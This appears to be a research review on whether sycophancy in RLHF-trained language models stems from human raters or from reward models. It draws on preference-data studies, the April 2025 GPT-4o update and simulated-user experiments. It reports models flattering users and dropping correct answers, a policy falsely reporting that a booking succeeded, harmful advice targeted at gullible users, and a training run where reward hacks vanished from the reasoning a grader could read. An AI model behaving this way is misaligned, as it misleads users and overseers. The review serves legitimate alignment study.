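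The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually preferred an explained correction to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of a sycophantic answer and an explained correction. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

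The 95% figure is weak evidence about raters, because the crowdworkers never judged the bare corrections. They too might have preferred a full paragraph to a one-line denial. On the explained corrections, people and the reward model became less reliable on the same kind of question, as would happen if the reward model had inherited its raters' mistakes. But there are three reasons to be cautious about this interpretation.

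- Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. A preference for agreement could have come from either.
- A related reward model had picked each sycophantic answer out of thousands. If the two reward models share faults, the test contains unusually many answers that exploit them.
- Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their items may be true, so R* is least certain where the sycophantic answers did best.

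The crowdworkers also did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Users who rate answers to their own questions might do worse.

### Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues also measured three behaviors in a policy selected by this reward model's scores: praising an argument more when the user likes it, changing an answer to fit the user's belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for honest answers and the assistant agrees.

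When choosing among up to 32 answers, the ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic ones than the version with the added exchange. The two have identical parameters, so the ordinary model had some ability to identify more truthful answers but gave truth less weight when nobody had asked for it. This weighting could have come from the human labels, the AI labels, or a failure to learn what the raters wanted.

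Using the ordinary reward model to choose among several answers still reduced two of the three habits, changing answers and repeating mistakes, compared with taking a single answer. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased praise and repeated mistakes increased. All three habits were present before that training began, so the reward model did not create them. Sharma and colleagues argue that training would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it, but the sycophancy remained.

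A further test sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions from a policy told to be sycophantic. The answer the Claude 2 reward model ranked best was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The difference of roughly 50 points combines rater error, reward-model error and any effect of the AI labels.

### Why a tilted reward model does not prove tilted raters

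Shapira and colleagues, who proved theorems about how a bias passes from labels to policy, also measured how often public reward models favor agreement. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

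They then tested whether this tilt, measured on one model's answers, predicts how selection affects another model's answers. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-n to the second model's answers. As n grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favored correction.

Shapira and colleagues did not ask any raters, so their results do not show that raters favored agreement on the same 30 to 40% of prompts, even though all three reward models had learned from human comparisons. Several other explanations fit the results. The instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their stance, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Their list of prompt templates also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement may have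 been right on some prompts.

A reward model can also learn to favor agreement with users' false beliefs even when its raters dislike such agreement. In an invented example, users are right in 90% of comparisons, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 80% of those. Users are wrong in the other 10%, and raters prefer agreement in only 30% of those. A reward model that doesn't distinguish the two cases will learn the average, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%, and will therefore favor agreement even when users are wrong. The mechanism requires only that users are usually right and that the reward model is worse than its raters at detecting users' errors.

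Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people, though without a ground truth to check either against. They wrote 100 prompts that express an opinion and had GPT-4o produce two versions of each answer, one more sycophantic than the other. Both versions were rewrites, so that side effects of rewriting would largely cancel. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models trained on a public preference dataset chose it at a similar rate. Three general language models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time.

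On average, then, these reward models favored sycophancy little more than their raters did, while the AI judges favored it considerably more. The averages may hide errors that cancel out, because the reward models still disagreed with the human majority on many individual pairs. But if people were nearly indifferent between the answers, the majority of three raters is partly chance, and even a good predictor would often miss it. The same method did find large reward-model errors on jargon and vague answers, where the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

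The sycophantic versions were also mild. One began with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then described real benefits. Preferring such an answer is a matter of taste, and it does not show what raters or reward models do when agreeing means endorsing something false.

### What raters chose when the user was wrong

To find out, one has to sort existing preference data by whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) did this for three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as users. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers broke down into pairs.

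An AI grader judged whether each user claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also flagged inappropriate agreement (failing to challenge a claim that needed correction) and inappropriate pushback (strongly challenging a valid claim). The grader matched human verdicts on 92% of 299 examples in one check and 93% of 99 in another.

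The first four rows below give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two rows give the corresponding difference for the two flags.

| Gap in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
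| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Raters preferred agreeable answers, but much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. They favored inappropriate agreement by at most 2.3 points, and in all three datasets they avoided inappropriate pushback by a slightly wider margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

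The gaps are small partly because, in at least 80% of comparisons, either both answers were flagged for inappropriate agreement or neither was. Where only one was flagged, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Optimization can enlarge a preference as small as the one in HH-RLHF. If a reward model turned the 58% into a constant reward difference, a policy that agreed inappropriately 20% of the time before optimization would do so about 32% of the time afterward, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5. This calculation assumes that raters chose the flagged answers because of the agreement, but the answers also differed in other ways.

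The preference for agreeable answers was stronger overall in HH-RLHF, but the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where agreement is most likely to be a mistake. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who label answers to their own prompts will favor agreement more, because they share the belief in question. A user who describes a quarrel with a friend and then votes on the answers has a stake that a hired rater lacks. But Chatbot Arena also differs from the other datasets in its topics, its users and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of people labeling answers to their own prompts.

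Even in Community Alignment, which looks neutral as a whole, the gap varies by type of claim. Among American raters, it was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims (375 comparisons) and −14.2 points on contested claims about the user's own character. A reward model trained on the full dataset would learn some mixture of these preferences.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined labels but did not train a reward model on them, so their figures are evidence about raters, with an AI grader deciding what counted as true. The figures also make the invented example above more plausible. As the researchers point out, a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims, where agreement is rewarded for good reasons, can still learn that agreement in general earns reward.

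### What the label records leave out

A clear preference for agreement in the labels can have more than one explanation. A rater may share the user's misconception, want to be kind, or be too tired to check. The records seldom help distinguish between these explanations. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report that researchers typically get the prompt, the answers, the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. The rater's workload, breaks, earlier assignments and state of mind are usually missing.

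Their concern is that stressful work could change what raters reward. Someone who has spent hours reading about violence or self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, then

observed preference = ordinary preference + f × δ

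With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, a 50-50 choice becomes 53-47, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry formula. This bias is systematic, so collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove it.

Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Raters who work for the same vendor on the same material may make similar choices. If raters fall into clusters of n, and choices within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. High agreement among them would therefore be weak evidence that their choices reflect the answers' quality.

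These figures are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a way to audit it, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labeling. They also distinguish their proposal from sycophancy, since a stressed rater might favor reassurance whether or not the user has stated a belief. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation will rise with the amount of distressing content the rater has seen. Only companies that hold records for individual raters can test this. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over a session and over time, after controlling for topic, model version and instruction changes.

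The cause of a rater's preference does not affect the split between rater error and reward-model error, because R_human already includes the effects of fatigue. It does affect the remedy, because shorter shifts would help a tired rater but not one who believes the misconception.

### Sycophancy that starts before the reward model

Raters and reward models can only cause changes that happen after they enter training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released assistants. The intermediate versions came after fine-tuning on example answers or, in some families, after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward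 model.

One study used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability a model gave each option. The model's lead is the logarithm of the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's probability, measured before anyone suggests an answer. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

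Suppose that a base model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the user's suggested answer 10%, a gap of about 1.9 in natural-log probability. An assistant gives them 98% and 0.5%, a gap of about 5.3. If the user's suggestion shifts both gaps by 2.5 towards the suggested answer, the base model changes its answer and the assistant does not, although both give the suggestion the same weight. Counting changed answers would therefore make the assistant look less deferential when it is only more certain.

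Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by the push. They also gave some sources more weight than others, favoring a professor, for example, over a stranger who is usually wrong. On ten comparisons of sources and wordings across four datasets, base models and their released descendants ranked the two suggestions the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Later training often strengthened these differences but did not create the ranking.

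The tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects had a different origin. After a correct answer, the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6 and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative answer, most released models dropped firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

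This habit appeared as soon as developers had fine-tuned the models on example answers, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave way most often, and DPO reduced the habit. In the OLMo 2 family, each later stage increased it. Neither raters' comparisons nor a reward model can explain a habit that appeared before either was used, although the people or models that wrote the example answers may have passed on their own tendency to give way.

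The two origins help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some measured whether models deferred to a claim in the prompt and found that base models did, while others measured whether models gave way to an objection and attributed this to later training. Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read only the answer letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

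### Preference training without human preferences

Sycophancy can also grow during preference training when no person has chosen between the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% after fine-tuning on example answers to 32% after DPO.

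The preference data contained nothing that looked sycophantic. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and in those the user asked for an update that both answers supplied. But in nearly half of the pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one came from a much smaller model in the same family. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one.

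Blank and colleagues trained a new version on these pairs alone, and it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers without the rejected ones produced less than half the increase. The policy was evidently learning from the difference between the two models. DPO raises the probability of answers that the model behind the chosen answers is more likely to write than the model behind the rejected ones, and this effect apparently extends to situations the data didn't cover. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate.

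The same could happen with human raters who make no mistakes. If they choose the better answer in every pair, and the better answers mostly come from a more sycophantic model, the labels will favor that model's overall style. The reward model could then favor giving in when a user objects to a correct answer, even though the raters would not. This would be an error in the reward model, even though the labels were correct. Blank and colleagues did not test human labels, and the effect was much weaker when the data came from a varied pool of models and GPT-4.1 was the judge.

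An AI judge's instructions may also be a source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 desirable values chosen as likely to encourage agreement. The criteria for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model using criteria that emphasized each value and, separately, criteria that emphasized its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasized the values, 36.9% when they emphasized the opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge, so the criteria raised or lowered the rate only slightly. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect had no consistent direction.

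Some sycophancy depends on what is in the prompt. The same researchers gave 14 trained models a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase occurred without any change to the models' parameters, though training may have made some models more sensitive to profiles.

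### How much belongs to each source

OLMo 3 gives the clearest breakdown of where sycophancy comes from, though only for one model and one kind of sycophancy. Its sycophancy rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after DPO. The increase came from preference data in which AI models, or a rule based on which model wrote the answer, chose the preferred answers. None of the increase came directly from human raters' choices, although the models that produced the data may have learned from human feedback themselves.

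Where people did supply the labels, raters probably contribute to sycophancy. Their preference for inappropriate agreement is slight on average. When only one of two answers agrees inappropriately, they choose it between 50% and about 58% of the time. The preference appears to be much stronger for some users and topics, especially when people ask about their own moral or personal disputes. A policy trained mainly on such conversations could become far more sycophantic than the averages suggest.

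The contribution of reward models trained on human labels to sycophancy is the least certain. They favored agreement on 30 to 40% of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, but any part of that preference could be inherited from the labels. The best direct comparison with people found similar average rates, but the answers it used were more often flattering than false. A reward model could still add a good deal of sycophancy by overgeneralizing from cases where the user is right, and nobody has measured this on false claims with enough raters per pair.

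These contributions can't be added up as shares of a total, because some are percentages of comparisons, others are rates of behavior, and they interact. A slight preference for agreement in the labels does more damage in a policy that already tends to agree. The evidence shows that sycophancy in a trained model is not a measure of rater error, because a model can become very sycophantic without any human preference labels.

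## Evidence from deployed systems and user feedback

Once a model is in use, its users can supply labels too. ChatGPT lets people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and OpenAI has turned those clicks into a training reward. Developers find the clicks attractive because they are free and arrive continuously.

### Users as raters

A paid annotator usually compares two answers to somebody else's question, while a user rates a single answer to their own. Users know what they meant to ask, whereas InstructGPT's contractors sometimes had to guess. But users are in a worse position to judge in other ways. They often ask because they don't know the answer, so they can seldom check it on the spot. They also have a stake in the answer and usually don't see a second, franker one to compare it with.

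Having a personal stake in an answer may affect how strongly people prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preference data for low-stakes and high-stakes claims. Among Chatbot Arena users, the net preference for the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 percentage points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Among HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were only playing the part of users, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, though other differences between the datasets may explain part of the contrast.

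Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. They add that users reveal a good deal about themselves in what they write, which lets a model adapt to each of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

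On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

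Changing the weights on reward signals can make a policy sycophantic even if no grader becomes less accurate. In this invented example, two reward signals score the same two answers.

| Invented scores | Primary signal | User feedback | Weighted 80/20 | Weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The candid answer gets the higher reward under the first weighting, and the flattering one does under the second. Which failure this is depends on whose judgment counts as R_human. If R_human is the users' judgment, the new weights bring the training reward closer to it, and the failure is rater error. If R_human is the judgment of paid annotators who would have preferred the candid answer, the new weights move the training reward away from it, and the failure is reward-model error. Anyone measuring either error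 on a deployed system therefore has to state who the raters are.

The tests before launch are clearer evidence of rater error. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Such tests track clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy that had exploited only a reward model, like the one that wrote the garbled gymnastics summary, would probably have done badly in this test. The users' approval counts as an error because the answers violated OpenAI's existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

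None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. These testers knew the Model Spec well and were the closest thing OpenAI had to a measure of R*. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

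After launch, OpenAI monitored the system for about two days, including through user feedback, before concluding that something was wrong. Users may approve of a flattering answer when they read it but tire of the flattery within days. OpenAI's first explanation is consistent with this, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users come to dislike, but not with bad advice that they continue to believe.

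Some of the sycophancy may not have come from the reward. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt (the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation) both during the episode and after the rollback. The hacker pointed to changes between the two versions that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI has not confirmed this as a cause, but its first remedy was to edit the system prompt. OpenAI also found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

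OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not disclosed the weights, the size of the A/B test or how much users preferred the new version. It also hasn't disclosed whether the clicks entered training directly or through a model that predicted them. Such a model, if there was one, could have rated flattery higher than users themselves would, and OpenAI published no scores that would reveal this. The episode is good evidence that user approval can rise while answers get worse by the developer's own standard, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from users approving flattery and how much from a model overrating it.

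### How people rate advice that takes their side

Controlled experiments can show whether people prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Each participant saw only one kind of reply. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

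| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Quality of the reply | Would return for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more, and often described the models that produced them as objective or fair. They rated replies labeled as human higher than the same replies labeled as AI, but the label did not significantly change how much sycophancy shifted their judgments of the conflict.

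These ratings measure R_human directly, without a reward model. How far they establish rater error depends on the standard for judging who was in the wrong. For the imagined conflicts, the standard is the forum's verdict, which reflects that forum's norms, but participants had no personal stake in these conflicts. In the live chats they did have a stake, but nobody independent judged who had been in the wrong, so some of the sycophantic replies may have been right. Each design partly makes up for the other's weakness, and people rated the sycophantic reply higher in both.

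The replies also changed the people who rated them. If a reply has just persuaded someone that they were in the right, they will naturally think it was a good reply. Asking the same person again later would not necessarily correct the rating, and the raters' wish to return suggests that rewarding repeat visits could also favor sycophancy.

The size of the preference is harder to apply to training. The study compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones, because participants had often taken supposedly neutral replies as approval. A candid but kind reply might have narrowed the gap. Cheng and colleagues trained no policy on these ratings, so the ratings show which way users' approval would push a model but not how far.

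### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a policy does train on such approval. They simulated deployment, with language models playing all the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds: talks with a chatbot therapist, requests to book a ticket, questions about whether to try something harmful, and political questions. The users gave feedback on the policy's answers, and the policy then trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. This cycle repeated until the reward leveled off.

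Training used the simulated users' feedback directly, without a learned reward model, so R_train equals R_human and reward-model error is zero.

Within a few rounds, the policy learned to exploit its users. In the booking task, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded. This closely resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' theory, but here a policy learned the behavior by trial and error.

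In the therapy task, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who could be manipulated. These "gameable" users approved when the therapist encouraged a harmful habit, while the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while treating nearly everyone else properly. The same model gave harmful advice to a user whose description suggested gullibility and sound advice to one whose almost identical description suggested independence.

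Even such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve only of harmful advice, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A policy that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which gets 98% approval. A policy that can tell the two groups apart can get 100% by giving harmful advice only to the vulnerable users. It gains two points without losing approval from anyone else.

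When only 2% of users are gameable, the behavior is hard to detect because average rater error rises by at most 2 points. An approval rate of 70% estimated from 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a change that small could be sampling noise. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the behavior either, as the trained model scored about the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity.

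Williams and colleagues tried using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the policy switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The researchers built the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so it can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. They concede that one of the four settings, in which users give better ratings after taking up a harmful habit, is unrealistic. In most runs they also told the model that gameable users were gullible, though targeting emerged without that description too. The simulation does show that a policy can find and exploit a small group of raters if their messages reveal that they are gameable. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more information for identifying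 such users, but no published study has tested a deployed one for this kind of targeting.

### Llama 4 and the public vote

LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes from users who don't know which models they are judging. In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on the site. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) reports that this score put it in second place but belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had judged.

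Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the released model the same prompts and used an AI annotator to compare its answers with the Arena version's. They also measured which traits Arena voters had favored in the summer of 2024, well before Llama 4. The first column below shows, in percentage points, how often voters chose the answer with more of a trait minus how often they chose the one with less. The second shows, in the same units, how often the Arena version displayed more of the trait than the released model minus how often it displayed less.

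| Trait | Arena voters in 2024 | Arena version against released version |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | +16 | +97 |
| More concise | −9 | −75 |
| More avoidant tone | −7 | −7 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −5 | −3 |

On all four traits, the Arena version differed from the released model in the direction that voters favored. It was also far more enthusiastic and used much more bold and italic text. Voters only mildly preferred longer answers, but the Arena version's answers were almost always longer than the released model's.

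Eisenstein and colleagues saw their policies' summaries double in length but could not say whether people would have approved. On LMArena, people did vote on the exaggerated style of an unreleased version of Meta's Maverick, and their votes put it second. Reward-model error alone can't explain that ranking, whatever method Meta used to tune the model. LMArena later added the released version, which ranked below several older models. A post quoted in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd.

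It is less clear whether the voters made a mistake. The Decoder reports that the Arena version fell from second to fifth place under "style control", which adjusts the ranking for features such as length and formatting. Some of its standing came from style, but it remained near the top. Style control can't establish how good the answers were, because length makes some answers better. It also can't detect a short, plain answer that was persuasive but wrong. Arena voters in 2024 favored, by 11 points, answers that the AI annotator rated as more factually correct, so they were not voting on appearance alone. Measuring rater error would require checking the 2,000 answers against known facts or an agreed standard.

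### Exploited graders in 2026

Developers now combine human approval with automatic checks and AI judges as sources of reward, but they do not publish how much each source counts. In its 2025 account, OpenAI says it considers several things when choosing reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, the Model Spec and whether users like an answer.

At least two reports by developers in 2026 describe exploited or faulty rewards during training. Both concern automated graders and neither concerns human raters.

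OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why successive models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. It traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in its other responses. Later training on text written by earlier models probably helped the habit spread to responses without that personality.

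This looks like plain reward-model error, but human raters might not have caught it. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" can be charming. A rater who sees one answer at a time has no reason to object, because the problem is the repetition across thousands of answers. OpenAI also does not say whether the reward signal was based on human labels. If it was, some of the error could have come from those labels.

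The second is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Signs of reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the task) rose by 26% in the solutions, while words related to hacking fell by 61%. Over the run, the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A developer who counted hacks by reading the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

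A count of two to none does not show that policies now exploit automated graders more often than people, because developers choose what to publish and the two failures are not equally easy to notice. People discover an automated grader's mistake when they read the output and disagree with the score, but a human rater's mistake is recorded as approval, and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate an answer that people liked. OpenAI's users and staff could see the goblins. GPT-4o's flattery was heavy enough to cause a public outcry, but a milder version could have earned the same approval in the A/B test and stayed in place.

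Without a measure of true quality, such reports also can't show whether a repair worked. OpenAI removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures and filtered those mentions out of its training data, and it can check the result by counting creature words. However, if a developer retrains a model that gives persuasive but wrong advice and user approval stays the same, the advice may have improved, or the model may have learned another way to win approval.

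## How each failure changes with model size

Developers can scale up RLHF by enlarging the policy, enlarging the reward model, collecting more preference data, or giving raters more training, time or tools. Policies, reward models and datasets tend to grow with each generation of models, but raters may not improve at all. Each change should affect the two errors differently.

| What grows while the rest stays fixed | Reward-model error | Rater error |
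|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Falls | May rise slightly |
| Preference data | Falls slowly | May rise slightly |
| Policy | Little change in tests so far | Disputed |
| Raters' abilities | Rises until the reward model learns from new labels | Falls |

The evidence for the top two rows comes mainly from simulations. Gao and colleagues got better results from larger reward models and more labels, though Aouad and colleagues' formula implies slowly diminishing returns. Once the reward model's mistakes are gone, selection acts more strongly on raters' mistakes, so rater error may rise slightly. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and the larger policy exploited a given reward model about as much as the smaller one.

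The bottom row may look odd. Suppose earlier raters approved an answer with invented evidence, and better raters now reject it. The rater error on that answer disappears, but the reward model learned from the old labels and still scores the answer highly. The inherited error now counts as reward-model error, and the total gap stays the same until the reward model learns from new labels.

### Two hypotheses about stronger policies

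One hypothesis is that reward-model error shrinks as reward models and datasets grow, while rater error increases as policies get stronger. This is because stronger policies write longer and more expert answers, and raters with the same time and knowledge catch fewer of the flaws.

The rival, less-to-gain hypothesis is that stronger models have less to gain from misleading raters because they are right more often. If raters usually approve correct answers, a policy that knows the answer can earn its reward by giving it honestly. The theorems of Shapira and colleagues support this, since a policy with firm knowledge of the facts shifts little toward agreeing with false beliefs unless optimization is strong.

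The hypotheses differ most clearly over accepted errors, which are wrong answers that raters approve:

accepted errors = number of wrong answers × false positive rate

Under the harder-to-check hypothesis, the false positive rate rises with the policy's size. Accepted errors also rise if the false positive rate grows by a larger factor than the number of wrong answers shrinks. The less-to-gain hypothesis predicts fewer wrong answers and fewer accepted errors. It makes no firm prediction about the false positive rate, which can rise even if no answer becomes more persuasive, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are mostly on hard questions, where raters also miss more.

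In the invented example below, raters accept 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them.

| Invented figures, out of 100 answers | Small model, 50 easy and 50 hard questions | Large model, same questions | Large model, 100 hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 40 | 20 | 40 |
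| Accepted errors | 28 | 12 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 35% | 60% | 60% |

On the same questions, the false positive rate rises from 35% to 60% while accepted errors fall from 28 to 12. Suppose the large model's wrong answers are also more convincing, so raters accept 90% of them on hard questions. Accepted errors would still be lower than the small model's 28 on the mixed questions, at 18, but higher on the hard ones, at 36.

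Accepted errors can never outnumber wrong answers, so as accuracy keeps rising on a fixed set of questions, accepted errors must eventually fall, however easily raters are fooled. The harder-to-check hypothesis matters most if people give stronger models harder work, and they have good reason to.

To find out whether one model's wrong answers are more convincing than another's, researchers should compare the models only on questions that both get wrong. Wen and colleagues did this for policies before and after RLHF, but all of them had about 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show an effect of size.

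### Early tests of sycophancy

The belief that larger models are more sycophantic goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The prompts introduced a user with a stated view and asked for the model's own opinion on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the larger models in the 2022 study agreed with the user more often, and that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

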